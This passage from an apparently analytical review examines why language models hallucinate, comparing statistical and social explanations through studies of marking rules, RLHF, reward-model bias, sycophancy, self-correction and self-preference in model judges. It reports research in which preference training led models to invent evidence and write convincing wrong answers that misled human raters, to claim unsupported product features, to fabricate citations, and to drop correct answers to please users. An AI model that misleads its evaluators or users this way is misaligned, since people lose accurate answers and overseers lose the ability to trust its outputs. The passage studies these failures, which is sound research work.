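Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models of the time, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which a model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary marking, this lowered every model's accuracy. GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer concerned with accuracy would have rejected the method. When the question stated the marking rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty.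 With no penalty, the models used the comparison to choose the better answer instead of abstaining.

Just stating the rule also helped. With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, GPT-5's average score without the double-checking rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the double-checking, and would have done better by answering nothing. They responded somewhat to the penalty but remained far too confident.

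The experiment shows that marking rules can change both which method looks best and how models answer. It doesn't show that right-or-wrong tests caused the models' overconfidence, because nobody compared models trained under different rules. Other parts of post-training may contribute. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites DeVilling's argument that training on human approval rewards sounding fluent and assertive over having good grounds.

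Abstaining also loses correct answers, and how many depends on how well a model can pick out its own mistakes. A model that is right about 75% of the time when it is 75% confident may still be unable to tell which of those answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that answers every question and gets 25% wrong. To reduce that to 5% by abstaining, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. A developer might reasonably refuse to lose that many, even if the marking scheme penalised errors.

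### What a model represents about its own knowledge

To abstain at the right time, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks a fact. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku that provides such a sign, but it responds to the name in a question, not to the fact the user wants. A review of the paper gives the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as an example of someone whose name may switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the fact.

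This fits the singleton argument. A minor public figure's name may appear thousands of times in training text and their birthday only once or never. A model that relies on recognizing the name to decide whether to answer will abstain for names it doesn't recognize, answer correctly for celebrities and make things up about people in between. Kalai's birthday may be such a case, though nobody has looked for a similar circuit in DeepSeek-V3.

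Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, traces hallucination to a more fundamental problem. He argues that models represent meaning at the level of tokens, but only whole propositions can be true or false, so truth can't constrain what a model writes. He distinguishes this from models' lack of a reliable source of truths to learn from, which training only on true text would solve. Even then, a model would have no way to represent those truths as true. He proposes representing simple propositions directly in the model's basic layer of vectors, the lists of numbers that now stand for tokens. He also thinks that a model's inability to represent truth makes it different from Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter, who understands what truth is and could respect it if he wished.

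Mácha and Kalai's team agree that clean training text is not enough, but for different reasons. The birthday case favours Kalai's, because a model that represented every proposition perfectly would still lack a date that was missing from its training text. Claude declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin because the name was unfamiliar, and detecting an unfamiliar name does not require a representation of truth. Kalai and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's internal activity helps predict whether its answers are accurate. This is some evidence against Mácha, although the activity might reflect familiarity rather than truth.

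The mathematics can also work without a notion of truth. In a 2024 version of the bound, Kalai and Santosh Vempala define a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could produce, as *Innovation* (2026) explains. On that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

### What is left for the social account

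The bound holds without a speaker or audience, so the social account adds nothing to the basic explanation of invented facts in a base model. But people mostly use post-trained models, and the statistical account of their hallucinations includes an audience of a sort. Kalai and colleagues compare a model to a student who bluffs in an exam. The examiner never penalises bluffing, so the model lacks the deterrent that the Astral Codex Ten essay calls shame and that Mercier and Sperber would call concern for reputation.

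This supports the social account less than it might seem to. According to premise 4, false claims survive because no listener can check them. An examiner with the answer key catches every error, yet still encourages guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank one. A guess also needs no supporting reasons. A defender of the social account who treats the examiner as a listener therefore keeps the idea of an audience but does not use the theory of reasoning.

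Invented references look like better evidence for the social account, because people cite sources to convince others. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models from different stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations also raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the original three base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

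The bound concerns base models, so the increase after post-training is hard to attribute to it. The increase could come from marking that rewards answers without checking their sources. In support of this, Naboulsi trained an automatic judge on only the surface features of citations. The judge preferred the post-trained models' output 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations. The increase also fits the social account's idea that a model has learned to give listeners whatever support they ask for. Or the models may simply have been following an instruction to provide sources. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it did not. He concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could identify the cause.

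If one model were trained on arguments and another on dry records, and each fact appeared equally often in both kinds of text, the statistical bound would set the same minimum hallucination rate for both models. But the causal version of the social account predicts that the model trained on arguments would invent more.

The statistical and social accounts also differ over what a critic can do. On the statistical account, a critic should help somewhat, because recognising a valid statement is easier than writing one. A second reading should catch faulty sums, miscounted letters and contradictions. If neither the writer nor the critic has seen a person's birthday, criticism should do little more than prompt the writer to abstain, which a penalty for wrong answers could also do. The social account predicts that criticism brings out a stricter way of judging, and so has an effect that penalties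 and repeated answers can't reproduce.

The two accounts differ most clearly on whether it matters who appears to have made a claim. On the statistical account, a model accepts or rejects a statement according to what it has learned about statements of that kind, so it should be equally likely to reject a false date whether the date appears as its own answer or someone else's. If selective laziness carries over to models, they should be more likely to reject the date when it seems to come from someone else. The bound gives no reason to expect such a difference, though finding one would not show that models learned the habit from human argument.

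## How training could teach a model to assert like a speaker

Language models did not evolve, so if they assert things the way human speakers do, they must have learned it in training. The two possible sources in Premise 3 are the text that models learn from and the approval of people who rate their answers.

### What published text leaves out

A published article usually states a conclusion and gives reasons for it. Readers don't see the abandoned drafts, the author's doubts or a colleague's objections, and if the author later retracts the claim, the retraction often appears somewhere else. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) notes that the most powerful AI systems of the time all learned by imitating human language on a large scale. A system that imitates finished articles might learn to make and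 support claims without learning how people come to doubt them.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) raise the concern that models learn mostly from written internet text, whereas linguists have long studied how speakers hedge in settings such as presidential debates and student presentations. They suggest adding podcasts, news transcripts and conversations to the training text, but did not train a model that way.

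However, plenty of online text records objections. Wikipedia's editors dispute one another's claims on discussion pages. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a quarrel they had, and strangers often tell them they were in the wrong. Training on such text gives a model many examples of listeners rejecting a speaker's account.

Base models show what a model learns from pretraining alone. When Zhou and colleagues prompted base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 to say how certain they were, the models expressed doubt more often than certainty. Yao, Parihar and colleagues found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) that base models also take account of who makes a claim. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which someone recommended one of the answers. In every base model they tested, a professor's recommendation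 shifted the answer more than an unreliable person's did. Weighing sources this way is part of epistemic vigilance, so pretraining teaches some of the listener's role too.

The text a model is trained on may still teach it to overstate its confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work which found that models overstate their confidence when asked to express it in words, possibly because they imitate how people talk about uncertainty. But base models can also express doubt, so if chatbots seldom do, post-training is the likelier cause.

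### How preference training works

Preference training usually starts from a model that has already learned from example answers. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives every answer a score, and in the usual method the scores have this meaning:

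probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores two points more than B, for example, the reward model predicts that raters will prefer A 88% of the time. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the raters' choices.

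No step in this training checks whether an answer is true. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a rater approves of it, and whether the reward model predicts approval. Training directly increases only predicted approval. It makes answers more accurate only to the extent that raters notice errors and the reward model learns to predict their reactions. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that this is enough to explain confident falsehoods, because raters mark down answers that refuse or admit uncertainty.

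### Persuading the rater

Wen and colleagues tested whether preference training makes models more accurate or only more convincing. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned twice as much for a correct decision. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a model's program worked.

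The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One predicted how people rate arguments about such passages, and the other predicted which answers people prefer in general chatbot use.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in overall approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
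| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. On the reading task, they invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but readers found it more convincing afterwards, and the models' arguments for wrong answers were less often self-contradictory. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people much less often. This is better evidence than a comparison of finished chatbots because changing the reward changed the behaviour.

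The experiment is limited because it used small models from 2023 and gave people little time to check the answers. The programming result also complicates the idea that models learn persuasion from an audience. Two simple automatic tests, chosen to resemble the tests people write, provided the reward during that training, and no person rated the programs. Even so, people found it harder to spot errors in the resulting programs, partly because the programs were less readable. An incomplete check can therefore lead a model to produce convincing errors even when nobody has rewarded it for being convincing.

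*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studied claims made without support, which are closer to hallucination. In an imaginary shop, a model helped customers choose a product, and the researchers controlled what it knew about a feature the customer wanted. When Llama-3-8b had no information about the feature, it claimed the product had it in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the rate of such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

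The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products and treated the probability it gave each answer as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between these beliefs and what the model told customers. It is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs exactly and 1 if the two are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, more than it had become confused about it.

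This training aimed at immediate customer satisfaction, which gives a model an unusually strong incentive to overpromise. Unverified claims rose by 55.6% in the shop but by only 9.4% in a broader test covering 100 kinds of assistant.

### How raters treat expressions of doubt

Zhou and colleagues examined human ratings that developers had used to train a reward model. Raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain it's". They also slightly preferred plain texts to emphatic ones, so they were penalizing doubt rather than rewarding displays of certainty. In line with these ratings, the version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF stressed certainty more than it hedged, while the base version and the version trained on example answers both hedged more.

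Raters might have been right to mark down the hedged texts if those texts were also less accurate. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided this problem by giving five reward models the same answers with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer. When the researchers hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy in picking it out fell by an average of 22.6%. One of the five led a widely used ranking of reward models, so the bias is not limited to old or weak ones. The researchers did not train chatbots with these reward models, so the result shows what such training would reward but not how much a chatbot would learn from it.

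*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) supplies part of the missing step. It reports that reward models favoured answers with high stated confidence regardless of their quality, and that correcting this bias during training improved models' calibration without reducing their performance.

### Confidence after post-training

A model can word an answer assertively even when it gives that answer a low probability. Post-training appears to affect the probabilities as well as the wording. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five models before and after post-training. Wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95% became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. In Qwen3-8B, these confident errors rose from 50 to 1,768, while wrong answers of all kinds rose by only about 14%.

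Part of the increase came from the chat format. But when the researchers gave post-trained models from three families the same bare prompts as the base models, the post-trained models still made confident errors 4 to 14 times as often. Training on example answers contributed by concentrating probability on fewer options, and preference training then contributed by increasing the most likely option's lead over the others. Limiting how far that lead could grow reduced confident errors by up to 35.3% compared with ordinary preference training.

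Raters' approval is only one cause of overconfidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning damaged the calibration of a small Qwen3 model, and that later training on examples restored it. The examples included correct answers written by the model itself and exercises in evaluating its own answers. Training on example answers can improve or harm calibration, probably depending on what the answers contain.

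These experiments used open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading commercial systems. But the leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested were overconfident too.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when this makes its answers less accurate. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), early work by Ethan Perez and others found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. Later work extended the term to cover abandoning a correct answer under pressure and protecting a user's self-image.

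Reward models are sycophantic too. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model preferred the correct answer and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then preferred the user's suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. This seems to support the usual explanation, that models become sycophantic because raters like agreement.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation by measuring sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models. Three tests per model, covering facts, opinions and personal advice, gave nine comparisons. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of them, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

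The advice test included posts from "Am I the Asshole" in which the community had sided against the writer. Researchers scored replies for faults such as validating the user or accepting a doubtful premise. Base models scored between 41% and 53%. Training on example answers raised the scores to between 75% and 84%, and preference training then changed them by no more than four points. The example answers made these models agreeable, although the text that base models learn from may include many blunt replies to such posts.

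Approval could still be a cause, because many open models learn from example answers that other chatbots wrote. If those chatbots had been through preference training, the examples could pass on what raters had rewarded. Example answers also reflect what developers think a good assistant sounds like. Yang and colleagues emphasise this, and conclude that developers' choice of data may matter more than raters' preferences.

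On factual questions, base models in the same study abandoned correct answers more often than trained ones. But when Yao and colleagues had a user reply only, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models mostly kept their answers, and every post-trained model dropped correct answers more often than its base model. The type of objection may explain the different results. Yang's group used a series of objections that added arguments and citations, and base models already give weight to a claim with a credible source.

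Yao's group also shows why counting changed answers can mislead. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and a wrong one 10%, a lead of eight to one. A user's suggestion that cuts the lead to two to one has a large effect but leaves the answer unchanged. A less confident model could change its answer after a much smaller effect. The researchers therefore measured the change in the lead and compared questions on which the model had been equally confident. After an objection that named another answer, most post-trained models abandoned high-confidence answers almost as readily as low-confidence ones. The researchers interpret this as compliance with the user rather than a response to evidence.

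Sycophancy fits the social account poorly. The argumentative theory predicts that speakers defend their own side and that listeners change their minds for good reasons. A model that drops a correct answer because a user disapproves does neither. Training for approval explains this behaviour more easily, since it can reward a persuasive argument in one conversation and giving way in another. The habit a model learns in post-training may be better described as pleasing an audience than as myside bias.

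### Readers who don't object

The social account also depends on readers failing to challenge false claims. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) suggests why readers might not challenge them. Hesitation or an obvious interest in being believed can make a listener doubt a speaker, but a chatbot doesn't hesitate when it is wrong and usually shows no sign of wanting anything.

Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals". The fluency and friendliness are real, but they don't carry the information they would in a person. Someone who explains a technical subject fluently has usually had to learn it, much as a gazelle that jumps high has to be healthy. A language model can produce a false answer as fluently as a true one, with no extra effort. People have learned to discount easily made claims in advertising because they can see that the advertiser wants to sell something, but a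 chatbot's fluency looks hard to achieve and it seems to have no harmful motive. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus compares the ways people judge more familiar sources and similarly argues that chatbots present a new problem.

Maynard proposes a hypothesis without testing it experimentally. He accepts that vigilance is partly learned, so people might become suspicious of chatbots as they did of advertising.

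His idea has some experimental support. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational a chatbot was, the less people applied their usual scepticism about machines, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Giving people a way to verify the information helped restore some of that scepticism. A pleasant manner can therefore make people less vigilant without making a claim more plausible.

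Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people in the United States difficult questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's reply, then asked them to choose between relying on the answer and looking it up. When the reply began with an expression of doubt, participants chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, so a model that never hedges sounds certain even without emphatic wording.

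Other participants played 50 rounds with feedback, winning a point for relying on a correct answer and losing one for relying on a wrong answer. When the AI hedged only its wrong answers, they made the right choice 97% of the time. Another group saw five wrong answers stated confidently in the first 20 rounds. In later rounds, when the AI's wording was again a reliable guide, that group made the right choice only 86% of the time. People can evidently use a chatbot's hedging when it is informative, which supports Maynard's view that they are missing a cue. But repeated feedback is rare outside an experiment, especially for someone asking about a subject they don't know.

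### Does the theory of reasoning add anything?

The main objection to premise 3 is that approval explains these habits without any theory of how human reasoning evolved. If raters prefer confident, agreeable answers, training will produce them, wherever those preferences came from. The programming experiment strengthens the objection, because models learned to hide their errors from people even though the reward came from automatic tests.

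A defender can reply that this does not explain the preferences themselves. According to Mercier and Sperber, writers present one side because they want to persuade, which would explain why so much published text consists of claims with supporting reasons. On this theory, raters would have little reason to be vigilant, because they compare answers to other people's questions and never have to act on the answers.

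That account of raters is reasonable, but there is a simpler one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that raters short of time rely on superficial features, and that they judge an answer with both strengths and weaknesses by whichever stands out. Almost any theory of human judgement would allow for this. Publishing conventions could likewise explain one-sided articles, since editors ask for clear conclusions and limit the word count.

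The penalty for hedging is a better test, because a vigilant listener should want to know when a speaker is unsure. The players in Zhou's game used that information well, yet raters marked answers down for hedging. If the theory is right, the difference should come from what each group stood to lose. Researchers could test this by making raters bet on the answers they choose, then training one reward model on those choices and another on ordinary ratings. The theory predicts that the first model would penalise hedging less. Betting might not reduce false claims much, though, since Wen's readers earned more for correct decisions and still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers from the model trained with RLHF.

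## Whether models judge others' claims better than their own

The social account, unlike the statistical one, predicts that a model will more readily reject a false statement when it seems to come from someone else. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing identical errors in either the model's own turns or the user's.

### One error in two places

A chatbot receives a conversation as a single text, with markers showing whose turn each part belongs to. A researcher can therefore put words in the model's turn that the model never produced. Tsui put a question in the user's turn and a wrong answer in the model's turn, then let the model continue. For comparison, Tsui put both the question and the same wrong answer in the user's turn and let the model reply in a new turn. Tsui counted how often the model reached the right answer.

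A model that corrects the error for a user evidently knows enough to correct it in its own turn. Tsui calls the failure to do so the self-correction blind spot and measures it like this:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

If a model reaches the right answer 28% of the time when the error is in its own turn and 80% of the time when the error is in the user's turn, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. Zero means the model does equally well in both cases, and a negative value means it does better with errors in its own turn.

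Tsui tested 14 open models that were not trained as reasoning models or had their reasoning mode switched off. The tests used three datasets. The easiest has 286 trivial errors, such as the claim that C is the letter after A. The second has 1,313 school mathematics problems, each with a mistake that GPT-4.1 inserted into the solution. The third has 448 harder mathematics problems with mistakes that language models actually made.

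| Dataset | Correct, error in user's turn | Correct, error in model's turn | Correct, error in model's turn followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%, but models varied widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, two commercial models that allow this kind of insertion, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%. The effect also appeared outside mathematics. In a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, Qwen3-14B got 99.6% right when the error was in the user's turn and 9.6% when it was in its own.

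### How easily the gap closes

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models evidently could already correct these errors but were not doing so.

Tsui suspected that the models' post-training had included few examples of self-correction, and counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in several post-training datasets. In five datasets of ordinary chatbot answers, the median example contained none of these words. In two large collections of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170.

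To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 traces that included corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematics, so it had probably learned to reconsider answers in general. Because the blind spot is measured as a ratio, a small part of the reduction came from the model becoming worse at correcting users. On school mathematics, its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 55.6% with users' errors but rose from 1.9% to 36.3% with errors in its own turn.

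Tsui also changed two models' behaviour by altering their internal activity. Tsui first recorded this activity at the end of each error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's. The average difference between the two recordings gives a direction that represents whose turn it is. Pushing the activity along this direction, towards the state produced by a user's error, raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%. A push of the same size in a random direction had no effect. "Wait" barely moved the activity along this direction, so it must work another way.

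Reasoning models, whose training includes many corrections, had little or no blind spot. In a few cases they did slightly better with errors in their own turn. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B averaged 11.7% across the three datasets. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, about the same as its 84.3% with reasoning on.

### Errors that models really make

The 64.5% figure applies to errors that Tsui inserted, many of which the models would rarely have made themselves, so it doesn't measure how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use.

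Tsui therefore also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in the user's turn, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Of the factual errors, which are the closest to hallucinations, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 4 of 76 and Llama-3.1-8B corrected 14 of 130. Tsui treats the percentages as a lower bound on the share of errors the models knew enough to catch. Some of the corrections may have been luck, though, because a second attempt at a question sometimes succeeds. The models left about nine in ten of their own errors uncorrected even when the errors seemed to come from someone else, which counts against the social account.

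*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests why real errors may be harder to correct. It found that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The paper proposes that strong models make fewer shallow mistakes, so the ones that remain are deeper. A model that has misunderstood a problem will probably misunderstand it again when checking the answer.

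Inserted errors may also be poor training material. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise and correct mistakes inserted into the models' reasoning. The models hardly improved even on simple tasks, and when they noticed a mistake of their own, they often repeated it. The researchers attribute this to the difference between inserted mistakes and the models' own. Tsui's training traces came from reasoning models correcting themselves, which may be why they worked better. But Tsui measured the improvement on inserted errors, so it is unclear whether the trained model catches more of its own.

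### Whose turn it is and who wrote the words

Tsui's two conditions differ both in who seems to be speaking and in whether the model is expected to say more. A model can stop after a complete answer in its own turn, but a user's message calls for a reply. The blind spot may therefore partly measure how readily a model reopens a finished answer rather than how leniently it judges one. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of position in the conversation, and makes no claim about authorship.

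*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this reading. In one experiment, a model had to say which of two numbers was even. The researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one and asked for a final answer in a new turn. The model changed the answer 74.5% of the time, although some trials also included advice from another model. Asking again may be enough to make a model correct an obvious error in its own turn.

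The benchmark also doesn't measure how models treat facts they haven't learned. If a model never corrects a user's error, Tsui's formula sets the blind spot to zero. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't replace a false birthday for Adam Kalai with the true one, whether the false date came from a user or from the model itself. It might still be more likely to question a user's date than its own, but the benchmark counts only correct answers. A version that counted expressions of doubt would better test the social account of the most common kind of hallucination.

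Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation of the blind spot. They use a number called the spectral radius, ρ, to describe how a small disturbance in a model's internal state grows or shrinks as the model writes. They argue that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, because errors then persist instead of fading. In their theory, a word such as "Wait" restores correction if its effect exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). But when ρ is 1 or more, this threshold is zero or negative, so any word would pass it. Petrova and Vejsiu admit that the threshold is vacuous in that range, which is the only range where their theory predicts a blind spot. To explain why "Wait" works, they use a ρ of 0.95, at which their theory predicts no blind spot. Tsui's explanation from training data is much better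 supported.

### False support for a wrong answer

In the exchange about the bottle of water, Claude gave a doubtful answer and then defended it with more unsupported claims. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied this pattern in two early chatbots, ChatGPT and GPT-4, using 1,500 yes-or-no questions of three kinds, such as whether a number is prime. GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. But when asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 said no. When asked about their false supporting claims in this way, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

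Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. The questions need several steps of work, which a model can't do before its first word, so it often committed to a wrong answer and then wrote an explanation to match. Asking the models to think step by step made them much more accurate. But when GPT-4 still went wrong, about 95% of its failures included claims it could recognise as false when they were presented separately.

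This resembles a person who picks an answer and then finds reasons for it. But the question in the new session didn't attribute the claim to anyone, so there was no speaker to be strict or lenient towards, and removing the earlier answer was enough. The statistical account can explain that too, because checking one claim is easier than writing a correct explanation, and a model trained on coherent text tends to stay consistent with what it has already written.

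If the earlier conversation is what misleads a model, it should review its work better in a fresh session. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, technical documents and presentation scripts). Song inserted five errors into each piece and had the same model review the pieces under different conditions. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of inserted errors that were found.

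| Review by the same model | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, with only the finished work | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review after seeing the first | 21.7% |

The fresh review was reliably better than a second review in the same session, but its small lead over a single review in that session could easily be chance (p = 0.26). An earlier version of the paper also claimed a clear advantage over the single review, but Song narrowed the claim after averaging over repeated runs and excluding one whose records could not be verified. Even the fresh review found only 27% of the inserted errors. Claude had not made those errors and so had no reason of its own to defend them. A test with its real mistakes might show a larger difference.

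### Models that favour their own text

In the human experiment on selective laziness, many participants rejected their own argument when they thought it was a stranger's. Models acting as judges, by contrast, often favour their own work even when they aren't told it is theirs. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Each judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them, by an average of 1.22 positions out of eight. Even the models that gave the weakest answers did this, and knowing which model had written an answer did not explain the preference.

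Models may be lenient towards their own claims because the text is familiar. According to *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), judges prefer text with low perplexity, meaning text they find easy to predict, whether or not they wrote it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favour their own outputs more when they recognise them as their own. These explanations are compatible, since a model's own writing is usually predictable to it. If familiarity is the main cause, moving a hallucination into the user's turn won't remove all of the leniency, because the words are just as familiar there.

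Some of a judge's apparent favouritism towards its own answers comes from uncertainty. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and Nguyen, 2026) took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and compared how often it voted for its own wrong answer with how often it voted for another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge that finds a question hard will make both mistakes. On average, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in four earlier studies that the paper reproduced, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

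In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of familiar wording by having ten recent models each choose 20 story ingredients, such as events and characters, from the same list of 200. The models then rated their own and one another's selections on a seven-point scale. Without labels, they showed no overall preference for their own selections. This result accounts for quality and for how strict each judge was, and excludes two judges that mostly gave one of two neighbouring scores.

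The researchers then labelled selections either as the judge's own or as another language model's, and half of the labels were false. The same selections were rated about 4.9 on average when labelled as the judge's own and about 4.5 when labelled as another model's, whichever model had made them. All ten judges gave higher ratings to selections labelled as their own.

This is the closest counterpart to the trick in the human experiment, and it better separates the effect of the label from the effect of disagreement. The people who were shown their own argument as a stranger's also believed that they disagreed with it, whereas these judges had no dispute with the supposed author, so the label alone made them more lenient or more severe. However, a choice of story ingredients has no correct answer, so the experiment can't show that the severity was useful. Premise 2 requires listeners to reject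 bad claims more than good ones, not just to give strangers lower marks. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated output more leniently when it appeared in their own turn, especially if they had really produced it, although simply telling them that they were the author had little effect.

### Giving way to criticism

Kumaran and colleagues tested the effect of authorship using questions that have right answers. In their main experiment, Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers then told it how accurate another model was and what that model had answered, and asked for a final choice. The other model was fictitious, so they could set the advice as they liked. In half the conditions, they hid Gemma's first answer from it.

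Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden, but in only 13.1% when it was visible. Showing the answer also made Gemma more confident, though it added no new information. The effect disappeared when the researchers said that the visible answer came from a different model. Gemma then changed its answer in 33.2% of trials when that answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Gemma was therefore sticking to its own answer rather than to any answer it was shown.

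So far this looks like a person defending a position. But Gemma gave far too much weight to anyone who disagreed. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence by about 2.6 times as much as it should have, on average. In this example, the model should keep its answer, but a fall of that size would leave it only 37% sure, and it would switch. Gemma gave supporting advice roughly the right weight. The researchers therefore found no confirmation bias, which would have meant giving more weight to advice that agreed with the first answer. GPT-4o also held on to visible answers and gave opposing advice too much weight.

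In *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025), models compared conflicting arguments reasonably well side by side, but less well when one came from a user objecting to their answer. They accepted the user's counterargument more readily in that setting, whereas people with myside bias look for faults in whatever contradicts them. Detailed reasoning made the models more likely to give way, even when its conclusion was wrong. Casual feedback also swayed them more than formal criticism did, even when the feedback offered no justification.

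In Tsui, by contrast, models readily corrected users, perhaps because the users made a mistake without challenging anything the model had said. Once a user objects, a model must either defend its answer or agree with the user, and training for approval encourages it to agree.

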